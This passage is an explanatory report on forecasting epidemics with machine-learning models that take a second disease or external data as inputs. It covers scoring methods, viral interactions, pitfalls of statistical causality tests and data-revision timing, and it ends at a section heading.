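# Using one epidemic to forecast another: machine-learning models with cross-disease and external inputs

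## How an epidemic is forecast and how the forecast is scored

Epidemic forecasting means predicting how many people will fall ill with an infectious disease, or enter hospital with it, over the coming days or weeks. Public health agencies publish such forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV, a winter infection most dangerous to infants and older people), and researchers forecast many other diseases, including mosquito-borne dengue. Hospital managers use the forecasts to plan beds and staff. Most forecasts are based on the recent course of a single disease, but some forecasters also give their models data on a second disease, or on weather, internet searches or policy measures. The disease being forecast is the target disease, and the second one is the helper disease. A covariate is any data series, other than the target's own past, that a model uses to make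 a forecast.

### What is counted, and when the count arrives

A case is usually a person with a positive test, so the number of cases depends on who gets tested. In New Zealand in 2025, hospitals did most of the laboratory testing for the COVID-19 virus (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*), which skewed the recorded cases towards severe illness. Counts of hospital admissions with a laboratory-confirmed infection cover fewer infections but are steadier. Influenza-like illness (ILI) data record symptoms, typically fever with a cough or sore throat, often as a percentage of all outpatient visits. Several viruses cause these symptoms, and Plank and colleagues warn that a falling total can hide a growing epidemic of one of them.

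That problem led FluSight, the largest forecasting programme in the field, to change its target. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run this open challenge since the 2013–14 season and originally asked teams to forecast ILI. Then the pandemic changed people's habits of seeking care, and ILI figures began to include COVID-19 patients. From 2021–22 the target became confirmed influenza admissions (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*). The distinction matters for cross-disease work because ILI also counts patients with other diseases. If COVID-19 data improve a forecast of ILI, part of the gain may come from predicting the COVID-19 patients in the ILI figures, not from predicting influenza better.

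The cleaner data, hospital admissions, go back only a few years. For *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy* (2024), Wadsworth and Niemi had ILI percentages for every season from 2010 to 2023 but national admission counts for only two. RSV data are even more limited. The admissions series behind the CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) starts in October 2023, and US hospitals were not required to report between May and October 2024.

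Counts also arrive late and then change. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, followed every weekly influenza admission count from the US states through the 2024–25 season. The first figure came a median of four days after the week it described. About 17% of the state-weeks never changed after that, but on average a count needed 7.9 days to come within 20% of its latest value, and most of the states with the largest revisions reported too few admissions at first. For COVID-19 admissions in the same season, Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that in 18% of state-weeks the newest count available to forecasters later moved by more than a quarter. England's figures are much steadier, with average revisions of 1.3% for COVID-19 and 4% for influenza. (A model that someone tests afterwards on corrected counts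 therefore has an advantage that real-time forecasters lacked.)

The forecast date is the day a forecast is made, and the forecast may use nothing published after that day. The forecast horizon is how far ahead the forecast looks, usually one to four weeks. In the CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), for example, the newest count available on 2 December 2026 covered the week ending 28 November, and hospitals in most states had not finished reporting that week. The forecast ran three weeks past that count, to the week ending 19 December, for which it gave a likely range of 14,200 to 53,300 admissions, a nearly fourfold spread. Some authors call the first unreported week "one week ahead" and others call it "the current week", so the same label can refer to different horizons in different studies.

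A modern forecast is a probability distribution. Teams express it as quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with given probabilities. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, FluSight asked for 23 quantiles at three horizons in 53 places in 2024–25, which makes 3,657 numbers a week from each team.

### The simplest forecasts

An own-history model uses nothing but the target disease's past. Write y(t) for the latest weekly count, y(t−1) for the one before, and so on. The simplest useful version forecasts next week's count as

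ŷ(t+1) = a + b₁·y(t) + b₂·y(t−1) + b₃·y(t−2)

Each past value on the right side of the formula is called a lag. The forecaster chooses a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ to make the formula's errors over past weeks as small as possible. To forecast further ahead, the forecaster can fit a separate equation for each horizon, or treat the first forecast as data and run the formula again.

Suppose the last two counts were 130 and then 160, and fitting gave a = 0, b₁ = 1.5, b₂ = −0.5 and b₃ = 0. The forecast is 1.5 × 160 − 0.5 × 130 = 175. With these coefficients, the model predicts a rise half as large as last week's.

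Two forecasts need no fitting. "Same as last week" repeats the latest count at every horizon, so it gives 160. "Same as last season" repeats the count from the same week a year earlier, say 120. The first is the equation above with b₁ = 1 and everything else set to zero. This makes it a good baseline, because the other coefficients are worth having only if they lower the error on weeks not used for fitting.

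### Three scores

Suppose 200 people were actually admitted. The own-history model missed by 25, "same as last week" by 40 and "same as last season" by 80. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of such misses over many forecasts. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count more. A model that misses by 10, 10 and 40 in three successive weeks has an MAE of 20 and an RMSE of 24.5. A model that misses by 20 every week also has an MAE of 20, but its RMSE is 20. A hospital that can absorb small surprises but not big ones would prefer the second model, which has the lower RMSE.

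Both scores need a single number as the forecast. For distributions the field mostly uses the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out for the COVID-19 forecasts that US teams were then submitting. It begins with one prediction interval running from l to u. An 80% interval should miss the outcome 20% of the time, and that share is called α. If y is the outcome, the score for the interval is

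IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls below l, or rises above u)

A wide interval costs points for its width, and a narrow one costs points when the outcome lands outside it. The WIS combines K such intervals with the error of the median forecast m:

WIS = [½·|y − m| + Σ (α/2)·IS] ÷ (K + ½)

Suppose three forecasts have the same median, 175, and one 80% interval each, and the outcome is again 200. An interval of 150 to 210 contains the outcome, so its interval score is just its width, 60, and the WIS is (12.5 + 0.1 × 60) ÷ 1.5 = 12.3. An overconfident forecast of 170 to 180 has an interval score of 10 for its width plus 10 × 20 because the outcome is 20 above the interval, which gives a WIS of 22.3. A hedged forecast of 100 to 250 has a WIS of 18.3. If a forecaster gives only the median, the WIS is the absolute error, here 25. The score therefore has the same units as the counts,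 and lower is better. It is also "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

US programmes score eleven intervals and the median. Because the WIS grows with the counts, large states and epidemic peaks dominate an average. Evaluators therefore often divide by population, take logarithms before scoring, or report a relative WIS, which is the ratio of a model's WIS to that of a reference model. The choice of score may not change model rankings much. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* ranked models on 324 simulated epidemics, and RMSE and WIS gave most of them similar ranks.

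Naive forecasts do well on these scores. FluSight's baseline repeats last week's value, with a spread taken from past week-to-week changes. Mathis and colleagues found that only six of 23 models beat it in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 the year after. By 2024–25 it was easier to beat. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that its average WIS across states was 125, against 75 for the combined forecast of all teams. Repeating last season's values can also be hard to beat. For influenza, the disease-mapping platform *EpiGIS pro* reports a lower RMSE for this method than for the fitted forecasting model Prophet in Australia, Japan and Germany, at horizons of 4, 8 and 12 weeks. Prophet did better only in the United States, the fourth country compared. A study that adds a second disease therefore shows very little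 if it compares the result only with a poorly tuned model.

### The families of models

Regression with lags extends the equation above with more lags, more places or extra terms. It has few coefficients, and they are easy to interpret. A quantile regression fits a separate equation for each quantile to produce a full distribution. Simple models of this kind can forecast well. A basic quantile autoregression from Carnegie Mellon, which uses the series' own lags, was the only model to beat FluSight's combined forecast in both of the seasons that Mathis and colleagues studied.

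Boosted trees replace the equation with a long list of small decision trees. A tree might split the past weeks by whether the last count was above 150, then by whether it was rising, and assign a number to each group. The algorithm fits one tree, fits the next to the errors that remain, and repeats this hundreds of times. Trees capture thresholds and combinations that a straight-line equation misses. Because their outputs are averages of outcomes in the training data, a model trained on raw counts could never forecast above the highest peak in its history, so forecasters usually rescale the counts or forecast changes. *Flusion* (2024) describes a boosted-tree model trained jointly on all locations and several influenza data sources, alongside a version trained on admissions alone.

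Recurrent networks process the series one week at a time. They keep a list of internal numbers, called the hidden state, and update it with each new count, so in principle an event many weeks back can still affect the forecast. The usual type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has extra components that learn what to keep in the state and what to drop. Even a small LSTM has thousands of weights, which is a lot to fit for a disease with three recorded seasons.

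Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, read a whole window of past weeks at once and calculate how much each week should count in the forecast. They have even more weights to fit, so developers often train a "foundation model" on a huge collection of time series from many fields and then apply it to an epidemic with little or no refitting. Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues, in *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, tested five of these models on diseases including influenza, RSV, chickenpox and dengue, and reported strong accuracy in short-term forecasts. Language models can also make forecasts themselves. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, evaluated them on data that included China's monthly reports of cases and deaths from January 2009 to February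 2025.

Mechanistic models instead simulate how infection passes from person to person. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight*, a review of ten seasons, found that statistical models generally did better when the target was influenza-like illness (ILI), but that no type had a consistent edge once the target became hospital admissions. Ensembles, which combine the forecasts of many models, did well throughout. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise the forecasting programs for a new kind of ensemble, described in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. According to Bracher and Funk, it led the real-time leaderboards in 2025–26 for all three diseases it covered.

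### One disease at a time

Those leader boards are separate, as they normally are in national programmes. The CDC publishes separate forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. In early December 2026, 43 groups contributed to the influenza forecast, but only 12 had contributed to the RSV admissions forecast a few weeks before.

*Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK Health Security Agency forecast hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV, and cases of norovirus, a stomach infection. Each week the agency issued daily forecasts for the next 14 days. It used six models for COVID-19, five for influenza, three for RSV and one for norovirus. The eleven models for COVID-19 and influenza were all statistical, and all were what this report calls own-history models. They fitted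 smooth curves to recent admissions, used random walks or carried growth rates forward, with adjustments for place and day of the week. One influenza model also used the typical growth rate for the time of year, taken from earlier seasons, but none of the eleven used another disease's counts.

For influenza, combining the models reduced the error. The national ensemble's WIS averaged 5.62 × 10⁻⁷ per head, roughly 32 admissions a day in a country of some 57 million, while the individual models averaged 1.34 × 10⁻⁶, more than twice as much. For COVID-19 the ensemble and the individual models scored almost the same (4.69 and 4.61 × 10⁻⁷), probably because admissions that winter were nearly flat and so easy to forecast. Kennedy and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts had the right direction, counting a change of less than 20% over two weeks as stable. The national forecasts were right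 63% of the time for influenza and 56% for COVID-19, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The influenza errors were largest around the late-December peak. Models that fitted a smooth curve to the rise did worst there because their forecasts kept climbing, while models with flat forecasts did better. A model that uses only a disease's own past counts has no information about a turning point until the counts begin to turn, so this is where data on a second disease seem most useful.

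New Zealand's 2025 programme ran one mechanistic forecasting model separately for COVID-19, influenza and RSV, with different assumptions about the time between infections and the delay to hospital. Its separate model for estimating current trends borrowed slightly across diseases. The influenza and RSV series began only in January 2025 and were too short to determine how smooth the curve should be, so Plank and colleagues took their starting assumption about smoothness from the COVID-19 fit. Projections of total hospital demand also tend to be sums of separate projections for each virus. Bi, Bandekar and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024*, assuming no interaction between the viruses.

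A forecaster who does want to use a second disease has four ways to do it:

- **Input:** the forecaster adds the helper disease's past counts to the model as covariates, for instance as further lag terms in the equation above, and the model still forecasts only the target.
- **Two-stage forecast:** a first model forecasts the helper disease, and a second model takes that forecast as an input for the target.
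- **Joint model:** one model forecasts several diseases at once from all their histories.
- **Pooled training (also called transfer learning):** the forecaster fits the model on the histories of other diseases, which need not be inputs when it forecasts the target.

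## Why one epidemic can carry information about another

A second disease can improve a forecast only if its counts contain information about the target disease's future that the target's own past lacks. That information can come from four sources. Infection with one virus may change people's risk of catching another (biological interaction). The same weather, school terms or restrictions may make both diseases rise and fall (shared drivers). The same clinics and laboratories may count both (shared measurement). Finally, the two epidemics may rise and fall alike with no connection between them (similar shape). The sign and lag of the correlation, and the risk that it will fail next season, differ by source.

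### Interference and cross-immunity

Viral interference is the brief protection that infection with one virus gives against another. Infected cells release interferon, a signalling protein that makes nearby cells temporarily resistant to many viruses. People who stay at home with one infection also have fewer chances to catch another. Both effects should produce a negative link between the two epidemics within days or a few weeks.

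The best-known case comes from Glasgow, where a laboratory tested patients for 11 groups of respiratory viruses in 44,230 episodes of illness between 2005 and 2013. Rhinovirus, the main cause of the common cold, became rarer among these patients when influenza A peaked. Nickbakhsh, Mair and colleagues (2019), in *Virus–virus interactions impact the population dynamics of influenza and the common cold*, found that this negative correlation remained after they adjusted for season, patients' ages and the amount of testing. The two viruses were also found together in the same patient far less often than other pairs were (odds ratio 0.27). They then simulated a population to see whether influenza could produce this pattern by blocking colds for only a short time. Two days of protection cut cold infections by 23% at the influenza peak, and seven days cut them by as much as 61%.

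This correlation links the two viruses within the same month, so using it to forecast rhinovirus three weeks ahead would require knowing influenza's level three weeks ahead. Delayed interference would be more useful. According to *Interactions of SARS-CoV-2, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus influence epidemic timing*, higher influenza A activity was associated with a lower risk of infection with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, about four to six weeks later. If that link holds, current influenza counts would inform COVID-19 forecasts at the longest usual horizon.

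Cross-immunity lasts longer. It arises when the immune response to one virus also works against a close relative, as it seems to do for OC43 and HKU1, two coronaviruses that cause colds. *Projecting the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 through the postpandemic period* (Kissler, Tedijanto and colleagues, 2020) estimated, week by week, how many people each case of either virus infected in five US seasons from 2014 to 2019. It modelled the changes using the infections each virus had already caused that season and a smooth seasonal curve. Each virus lowered the other's transmission, but each case always lowered its own virus's transmission more. OC43 protected against HKU1 better than the reverse, and immunity lasted about 45 weeks in the simulation that best fitted the data. The useful input for a forecast would be the other virus's total infections over the season rather than last week's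 count. The effect becomes large only in years when the other virus has a big epidemic, as OC43 did in 2014–15 and 2016–17.

How one pair of related viruses interacts is a poor guide to how another pair will. Dutch health workers with high levels of antibodies against the cold coronavirus OC43 caught SARS-CoV-2 less often in the first months of the pandemic, according to *Recent infection with HCoV-OC43 may be associated with protection against SARS-CoV-2 infection*. But *High transmission of endemic human coronaviruses before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that earlier immunity to the cold coronaviruses made almost no difference among adolescents in the Philippines.

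For dengue and Zika, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Dengue virus has four types, and infection with one protects against the others for a time. After that, infection with a different type can cause worse disease, because the old antibodies can help the new virus. Zika is a closely related virus spread by the same mosquitoes, and it spread through Latin America in 2015 and 2016. *Impacts of Zika emergence in Latin America on endemic dengue transmission* (Borchering, Huang and colleagues, 2019) estimates that dengue in 2017 fell to 63% of its expected level in Brazil and 23% in Colombia. It also simulates a Zika epidemic that cuts each infected person's risk of dengue by 80% for an average of one year. In the simulation, dengue stayed low for 2.2 to 3.5 years and then rebounded, because the number of people without immunity had grown in the meantime. The Americas did report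 a record 3.1 million dengue cases in 2019, according to *Lying in wait*.

If cross-protection was the cause, the Zika counts of 2016 implied a lower dengue forecast for 2017 and a higher one for 2019. No model could learn that pattern from a single Zika epidemic. Cross-protection alone also doesn't fully explain the resurgence, in which dengue cases were concentrated in younger people. *Shifting patterns of dengue three years after Zika virus emergence in Brazil* could reproduce that age shift only by assuming that past infection sometimes also makes disease worse. *Prior dengue virus infection and risk of Zika* examined the effect of dengue on Zika and found fewer Zika symptoms among Nicaraguan children who had already had dengue.

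### The same mosquitoes, the same schools

When Borchering and colleagues looked for the interaction in case counts, they found the opposite sign. In Brazil, a thousand extra Zika cases in one fortnight were associated with about 2.9 times as many expected dengue cases in the next (95% interval 1.4 to 6.2). They included chikungunya as a check because the same mosquitoes carry it, but it belongs to a different family of viruses, so immunity to it should not affect dengue. More chikungunya was also associated with more dengue a fortnight later. The most likely explanation is that the same climate and abundance of mosquitoes favour all three diseases. Neither association appeared in Colombia.

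A shared driver usually produces a positive link, although two diseases that respond to the same weather in opposite ways would have a negative one. The lag depends on how quickly each disease responds, so the faster one can give early warning of the slower one. The link lasts as long as the driver keeps affecting both diseases as it did before. A shared driver can also hide an interaction between the diseases. Borchering and colleagues simulated places where Zika protected against dengue and conditions that suited Zika suited dengue equally well. Places with larger Zika epidemics did not show larger falls in dengue, despite the protection.

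### The same patients and laboratories

Dengue and Zika also share symptoms. Zika circulated in Brazil for more than a year before surveillance systems detected it, and doctors could easily have recorded some Zika patients as dengue cases. This kind of misdiagnosis creates a positive correlation between the two diseases' case counts in the same week, regardless of how the viruses interact.

Testing also creates links between recorded epidemics. In a bad influenza winter more patients seek care, so laboratories run more tests and find more of every virus. Howerton, Williams and colleagues (2025) found in *Using COVID-19 pandemic perturbation to model RSV-hMPV interactions* that the number of tests explained much of the year-to-year variation in RSV and its close relative human metapneumovirus (hMPV) in Scotland. Using the percentage of tests that are positive can produce the opposite error.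 Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests a week and 100 (10%) are positive for RSV. If influenza brings in 500 more patients, none of whom has RSV, the RSV share drops to 6.7% although the number of RSV patients has not changed. A model could mistake this for influenza suppressing RSV. Nickbakhsh and colleagues warn of spurious positive correlations in counts and spurious negative correlations in percentages.

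This kind of link can help forecast the reported count, because that count also includes the misrecorded patients. But the link arises within the same week, so it gives advance warning only if the other disease's count is published earlier. It can also disappear suddenly when a health service changes its testing rules.

### Curves of the same shape

Two epidemics can resemble each other because infections spread by the same process. Each grows while most people are susceptible, slows as they become immune, and then declines. The earlier curve can serve as a template for the later one, and the two are positively related once the forecaster aligns them. RSV and hMPV may be such a pair. Howerton and colleagues estimated that hMPV's transmission rate is 17% lower than RSV's, and a virus that spreads more slowly peaks later.

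That delay varies from place to place, however. Before the pandemic, hMPV followed RSV by 5 weeks in Scotland, by 3 to 7 weeks in three regions of Canada and by 19 weeks in Korea. In two other Canadian regions the outbreaks seemed to follow a two-year pattern, with later and smaller hMPV waves in years of heavy RSV. A forecaster who applied the Scottish lag to Korea would expect the hMPV peak more than three months too early. Two diseases can have similarly shaped epidemics even if they circulate at different times or in different countries, which makes pooled training possible.

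### Prediction without causation, and the calendar

Chikungunya counts may help to forecast dengue even though chikungunya does nothing to dengue. A forecaster needs only a series that moves first. The usual statistical test for this carries a misleading name, Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. It compares two equations for the target's count y in week t. One contains the target's own lags and a seasonal term S:

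y(t) = a₁·y(t−1) + … + aₚ·y(t−p) + S(t) + error

The other adds the same number of lags of the helper's count x:

y(t) = a₁·y(t−1) + … + aₚ·y(t−p) + b₁·x(t−1) + … + bₚ·x(t−p) + S(t) + error

On the weeks used for fitting, the longer equation's squared error is never larger than the shorter one's, because the two equations are identical when every b is zero. The test therefore checks whether the improvement is bigger than chance would give. If it is, the helper x "Granger-causes" the target y. The usual measure of strength is the logarithm of the shorter equation's error variance divided by the longer one's. If the helper's lags cut the variance from 400 to 320, the strength is ln(400/320) = 0.22. The measure has no sign, so it does not show whether the helper raises or lowers the target.

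In the northern hemisphere, the cold coronaviruses OC43 and HKU1 tend to peak in December and January, and two others, 229E and NL63, between February and April, as *A decade of endemic human coronaviruses* reports for Germany. Without a seasonal term, a model would find that the first pair predicts the second simply because it peaks earlier each winter. Suppose OC43 normally reaches 40 cases a week in mid-December and NL63 normally reaches 100 in early March. If OC43 reaches 40 this December, the count gives the forecaster no information beyond the date. If it reaches 60, the extra 20 cases are new information, but they help forecast NL63 only if winters with unusually high OC43 also tend to have unusually high (or unusually low) NL63.

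Each disease's series can be split into a part that repeats every year and a departure from it. Once the model includes the week of the year, only the departures can carry information from one disease to the other. If the departures are unrelated, the helper disease's coefficients should be zero, and estimating them only adds error. Adjustments like this can remove many apparent links. In the Glasgow data, 26 of the 55 possible pairs of viruses had significant correlations in the raw monthly figures, half positive and half negative. After Nickbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for typical season, age, testing and each virus's own persistence, the data supported links between only four pairs.

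A helper disease can still improve a forecast when seasons shift. If a cold spell or an early school term brings both diseases forward by three weeks, a forecast based on the calendar will miss the shift, but the helper's early rise may reveal it. The target disease's own recent counts may reveal it too, so the helper is useful only if it reveals the shift sooner.

### How hard it is to identify an interaction

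Surveillance counts are poor evidence about biology, and simulated epidemics are the best way to measure their limits because the investigator knows the truth. In *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,800 pairs of ten-year weekly series that resembled influenza and RSV. In some pairs, infection with one virus raised or lowered the risk of catching the other for one to thirteen weeks, and in others it had no effect. They then ran the standard methods on each pair. Transfer entropy tests for the same thing as Granger's test but does not assume linear relationships. Convergent cross-mapping checks whether one series can be used to reconstruct the other. A generalized additive model (GAM) fits a smooth seasonal curve to each virus and measures the correlation between the residuals.

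| Method | Detected an interaction that existed | Correctly found none |
|---|---|---|
| Granger causality | 80.6% | 31.0% |
| Transfer entropy | 92.1% | 33.3% |
| Convergent cross-mapping | 72.1% | 33.1% |
| GAM | 85.2% | 72.5% |

Three of the four methods reported an interaction in about two-thirds of the cases that had none. Granger's test did so even though Kramer and colleagues gave it the exact seasonal curve from their simulation, which nobody has for a real epidemic. The season affects transmission, but the counts also depend on how many people are still susceptible, which surveillance does not measure. Doubling the record to 20 years did not help, probably because more seasons of the same cycle add little information. The GAM did much better but cannot show which virus affects which.

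These are false positives for a biological interaction. A Granger result may still be right about prediction, since one virus's past can improve the fit for the other through the season they share. The danger is in reading it as an interaction and expecting it to hold when the season changes. Counting patients who carry both viruses doesn't easily solve the problem, because such counts systematically understate an interaction, according to Kramer and colleagues. *The pitfalls of inferring virus–virus interactions from co-detection prevalence data* (Domenech de Cellès, Goult and colleagues, 2022) is about this problem.

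A model can also miss a real interaction. Benhamou, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging perturbations to infer the population dynamics of human rhinovirus*, simulated an influenza virus that suppressed rhinovirus, and chose rhinovirus's seasonal curve so that the combined effect looked exactly as it would without interaction. Their model could not detect the suppression from six years of regular seasons, but it recovered the right answer when they added four years that included pandemic restrictions. As long as both diseases repeat the same cycle, a seasonal effect and an interaction can fit the data equally well, and only a shock that breaks the cycle can distinguish them.

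The 2009 influenza pandemic was one such shock, though far smaller than that of 2020. Several countries had disrupted RSV seasons afterwards despite imposing few restrictions. *The Role of Viral Interference in Shaping RSV Epidemics* treats this as an opportunity to study interference. In several European countries, the autumn rhinovirus epidemic may have interrupted the pandemic virus's spread. This observation led Wu, Mihaylova and colleagues (2020) to test the effect in human airway cells in *Interference between rhinovirus and influenza A virus*.

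### 2020–22: when the old relations failed

Restrictions against COVID-19 also suppressed other infections. Influenza A nearly disappeared from the United States and Canada. Nine of the 12 European countries in *Assessing the Impact of Non‐Pharmaceutical Interventions During the COVID‐19 Pandemic* (Heemskerk, Baliatsas and colleagues, 2025) detected almost no RSV in 2020–21. RSV then returned out of season, in spring and summer 2021 in France, Spain and the United States, and the Netherlands had two RSV epidemics in the 2021–22 season. Immunity had declined because little virus was circulating. In blood samples from Seattle, described in *Multiplex serology reveals age-specific immunodynamics of endemic respiratory pathogens*, antibodies rose and faded faster in children under five than in older people.

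Rhinovirus fell in spring 2020 but soon returned to roughly its usual level while influenza was still absent. Benhamou and colleagues used this period to test the Glasgow finding on North American data. If influenza holds rhinovirus down, rhinovirus should have spread more easily without it. They estimated that influenza A at its peak changes rhinovirus transmission by −2.4% in the United States (95% interval −5.1% to +0.3%) and by +3.5% in Canada (−0.2% to +7.1%). Both intervals include zero, and models without any interaction predicted the data as well in every region. They acknowledge that a brief effect in individual patients could still exist and not show up in national weekly counts. Even so, an effect this small would do little to improve rhinovirus forecasts. The two viruses' tendency to alternate also broke down in 2021–22 and returned afterwards, so a model trained on the earlier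 pattern would have been wrong during the disruption.

After the pandemic disrupted RSV and hMPV, a model that linked the two viruses predicted them better than one that treated them as independent. Howerton and colleagues fitted both models to Scottish data up to June 2018. In the linked model, the viruses shared a seasonal curve and RSV suppressed hMPV. In the independent model, each virus had its own season. The models did about equally well on held-out seasons before the pandemic, with correlations between simulated and observed RSV of 0.920 and 0.925. From 2021, the correlation for RSV was 0.789 with the linked model and 0.554 with the independent one. For hMPV, the correlations were 0.591 and 0.424.

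This is weaker support for interference than it seems. In the linked model hMPV has no effect on RSV, so the better RSV result must come from the shared seasonal curve and the other fitted values. For hMPV, the models' log likelihoods (scores that account for each model's uncertainty) did not differ significantly after the pandemic. The fitted interaction was also too strong to take literally, since each RSV infection would have prevented seven hMPV infections, although this fell to about one when RSV's effect was allowed to build up over seven weeks. Still, the comparison shows that two models with the same accuracy in normal years can differ widely once conditions change.

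Machine-learning models had the same problem. *DeCom* (Li, Qian and Glass, 2023) trained several on weekly US RSV cases up to mid-April 2021, after a winter with no RSV season, and forecast the following year, which began with the out-of-season wave. Over the 52 weeks, an LSTM that also received COVID-19 data had a state-level MAE of 71.1 cases, compared with 71.6 for SARIMA, a regression on past values that include the same season a year earlier. Over the first 12 weeks, the LSTM's error was 37.1, more than twice SARIMA's 14.8, so adding COVID-19 data did not solve the problem.

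Li and colleagues' own model, DeCom, first learned the normal seasons from data before 15 March 2020 and projected them forward as if the pandemic had never happened. A second component then learned the difference between that projection and what occurred. DeCom's MAE over 52 weeks was 41.7, against 55.8 for a similar model that learned everything in one step. Separating the ordinary season from the disturbance evidently helped, but the test covered only one wave in one country, and the model still left a lot unexplained.

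Adding the restrictions themselves as covariates is an obvious but difficult remedy, as Heemskerk and colleagues show. They related the weekly share of positive RSV tests to five kinds of measure, using two public databases that record when governments imposed them. Mandatory masks were associated with less RSV in one database (coefficient −0.23) and more in the other (+0.49). School closures were associated with much more RSV in one (+1.28) and had no clear effect in the other (+0.01). Only limits on gatherings and the closure of public spaces had negative coefficients in both, and the databases no longer agreed on these in the analysis of weeks when RSV was rising. A forecasting model would therefore have learned different effects from the same epidemics depending on which database it was trained on.

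By 2023–24, all three major respiratory viruses peaked in late December in the United States. Bi and colleagues' projections, which assumed that the viruses did not interact, totalled 1,029,000 hospital admissions, and the actual total was 1,007,000. The close match is only weak evidence that interactions are unimportant, because errors for the individual diseases partly cancelled. The COVID-19 projections were too high, while the RSV scenario closest to what happened gave 95,000 admissions against an actual 178,000.

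## Feeding another disease's past values into a forecaster

The simplest way to use a second disease is to add its past counts to a regression on the target disease's own history. The main difficulty is choosing which past values to use, because a figure in today's archive may not have existed on the day of the forecast.

### The regression with a helper disease

Let t be the latest week with a published count for the target disease, and h the forecast horizon in weeks. The regression is

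y(t+h) = a + b₁·y(t) + … + bₚ·y(t−p+1) + c₁·x(t−d) + … + cₘ·x(t−d−m+1) + g·z(t) + k·w(t+h) + error

- **y** is the target disease's weekly count. The model uses its last p values, with weights b₁ to bₚ.
- **x** is the helper disease's weekly count, and **d** is the number of weeks by which it arrives later than the target's. If both arrive together, d = 0. The model uses the last m published values, with weights c₁ to cₘ.
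- **z** is any other covariate with values only up to the present, such as the volume of internet searches, and g is its weight.
- **w** is a covariate whose value for the target week is already fixed, such as the week of the year, and k is its weight.
- **a** is a constant, and the error is whatever the other terms miss.

All the weights depend on the forecast horizon, so the other disease's latest count can matter a lot for a forecast one week ahead and very little for one four weeks ahead.

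McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) ran this regression with and without the x terms in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* They forecast COVID-19 case rates in 306 US hospital regions from the current rate and the rates 7 and 14 days earlier. The longer version added the same three lags of one extra series. Each extra series was another sign of COVID-19, such as insurance claims or searches about loss of smell, but the equation would be the same for a second disease. They fit each regression to the latest 21 days from all 306 regions, which gave 6,426 rows. They fit a separate regression for each of seven quantiles and each horizon from 7 to 21 days, or 105 regressions per forecast date.

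### What may enter on the forecast date

A forecaster can use only data released by the forecast date, for the helper disease as well as the target. The CDC releases ILI data each Friday for the week that ended the previous Saturday, so a forecaster working on a Thursday has ILI figures only up to a Saturday twelve days earlier. COVID-19 case counts, by contrast, came out daily in 2020 and 2021. *COVID-19 and Influenza Joint Forecasts Using Internet Search Information* (Ma, Ning and Yang, 2022) used ILI as an input for forecasting COVID-19 in those years. Its state-level models paired each week's COVID-19 figures with the ILI figure from the week before. Without that shift, the models could still have been fitted to archived data, but the newest ILI value would have been missing on the forecast date.

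For a forecast h weeks ahead, if the other disease's counts arrive d weeks later than the target disease's, the shortest usable lag is h + d weeks, counted back from the week being forecast. For example, if RSV counts arrive a week later than influenza counts, a three-week influenza forecast can use only RSV counts from at least four weeks before the week it forecasts. If RSV's effect on influenza takes two weeks to appear, the RSV counts needed to capture it directly are not yet available. Older RSV counts can help only indirectly, if they help predict the later ones.

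Ma and colleagues built this limit into their equations. For each of 23 search terms, they found the lag at which it best matched COVID-19 cases. If that lag was shorter than the forecast horizon, they used a lag equal to the horizon instead. People search for symptoms shortly before a positive test, so the best lags were short. For forecasts more than two weeks ahead, the rule replaced most of them, and the search data became much less useful.

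Revisions affect the extra inputs too. McDonald and colleagues rebuilt the data as they stood on each forecast date. The insurance series arrived three to five days late and kept changing for weeks, while a survey series arrived after two days and hardly changed. When they repeated the work with the final, corrected data, the forecasts appeared up to 10% more accurate than they would have been in real time. Two insurance series did about equally well on the corrected data, but the one with smaller revisions did better on the data available at the time.

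This method still leaves a mismatch, because the older rows used for fitting hold counts that have largely settled, while the row used for the forecast holds first estimates. If the first RSV figure is usually 15% too low, the shortfall will affect the forecast as a real fall in RSV would. McDonald and colleagues suggest, but did not try, estimating the final value first, which is called nowcasting. They also made one exception to their own rule by using the Google search series as if it had no delay, although it appeared at least a week late throughout 2020. They argued that nothing about search data makes the delay unavoidable.

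Covariates also differ in whether their future values are known when the forecast is made. School holidays and week numbers are fixed long before the target week, but the helper disease's count for that week is not yet available. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) calls the first kind "known" inputs and the second "observed" inputs. Some forecasting software accepts only known inputs, and a user who enters a helper disease's counts as if they were known gives the model information it would not have when making a real forecast.

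### Direct and recursive forecasting

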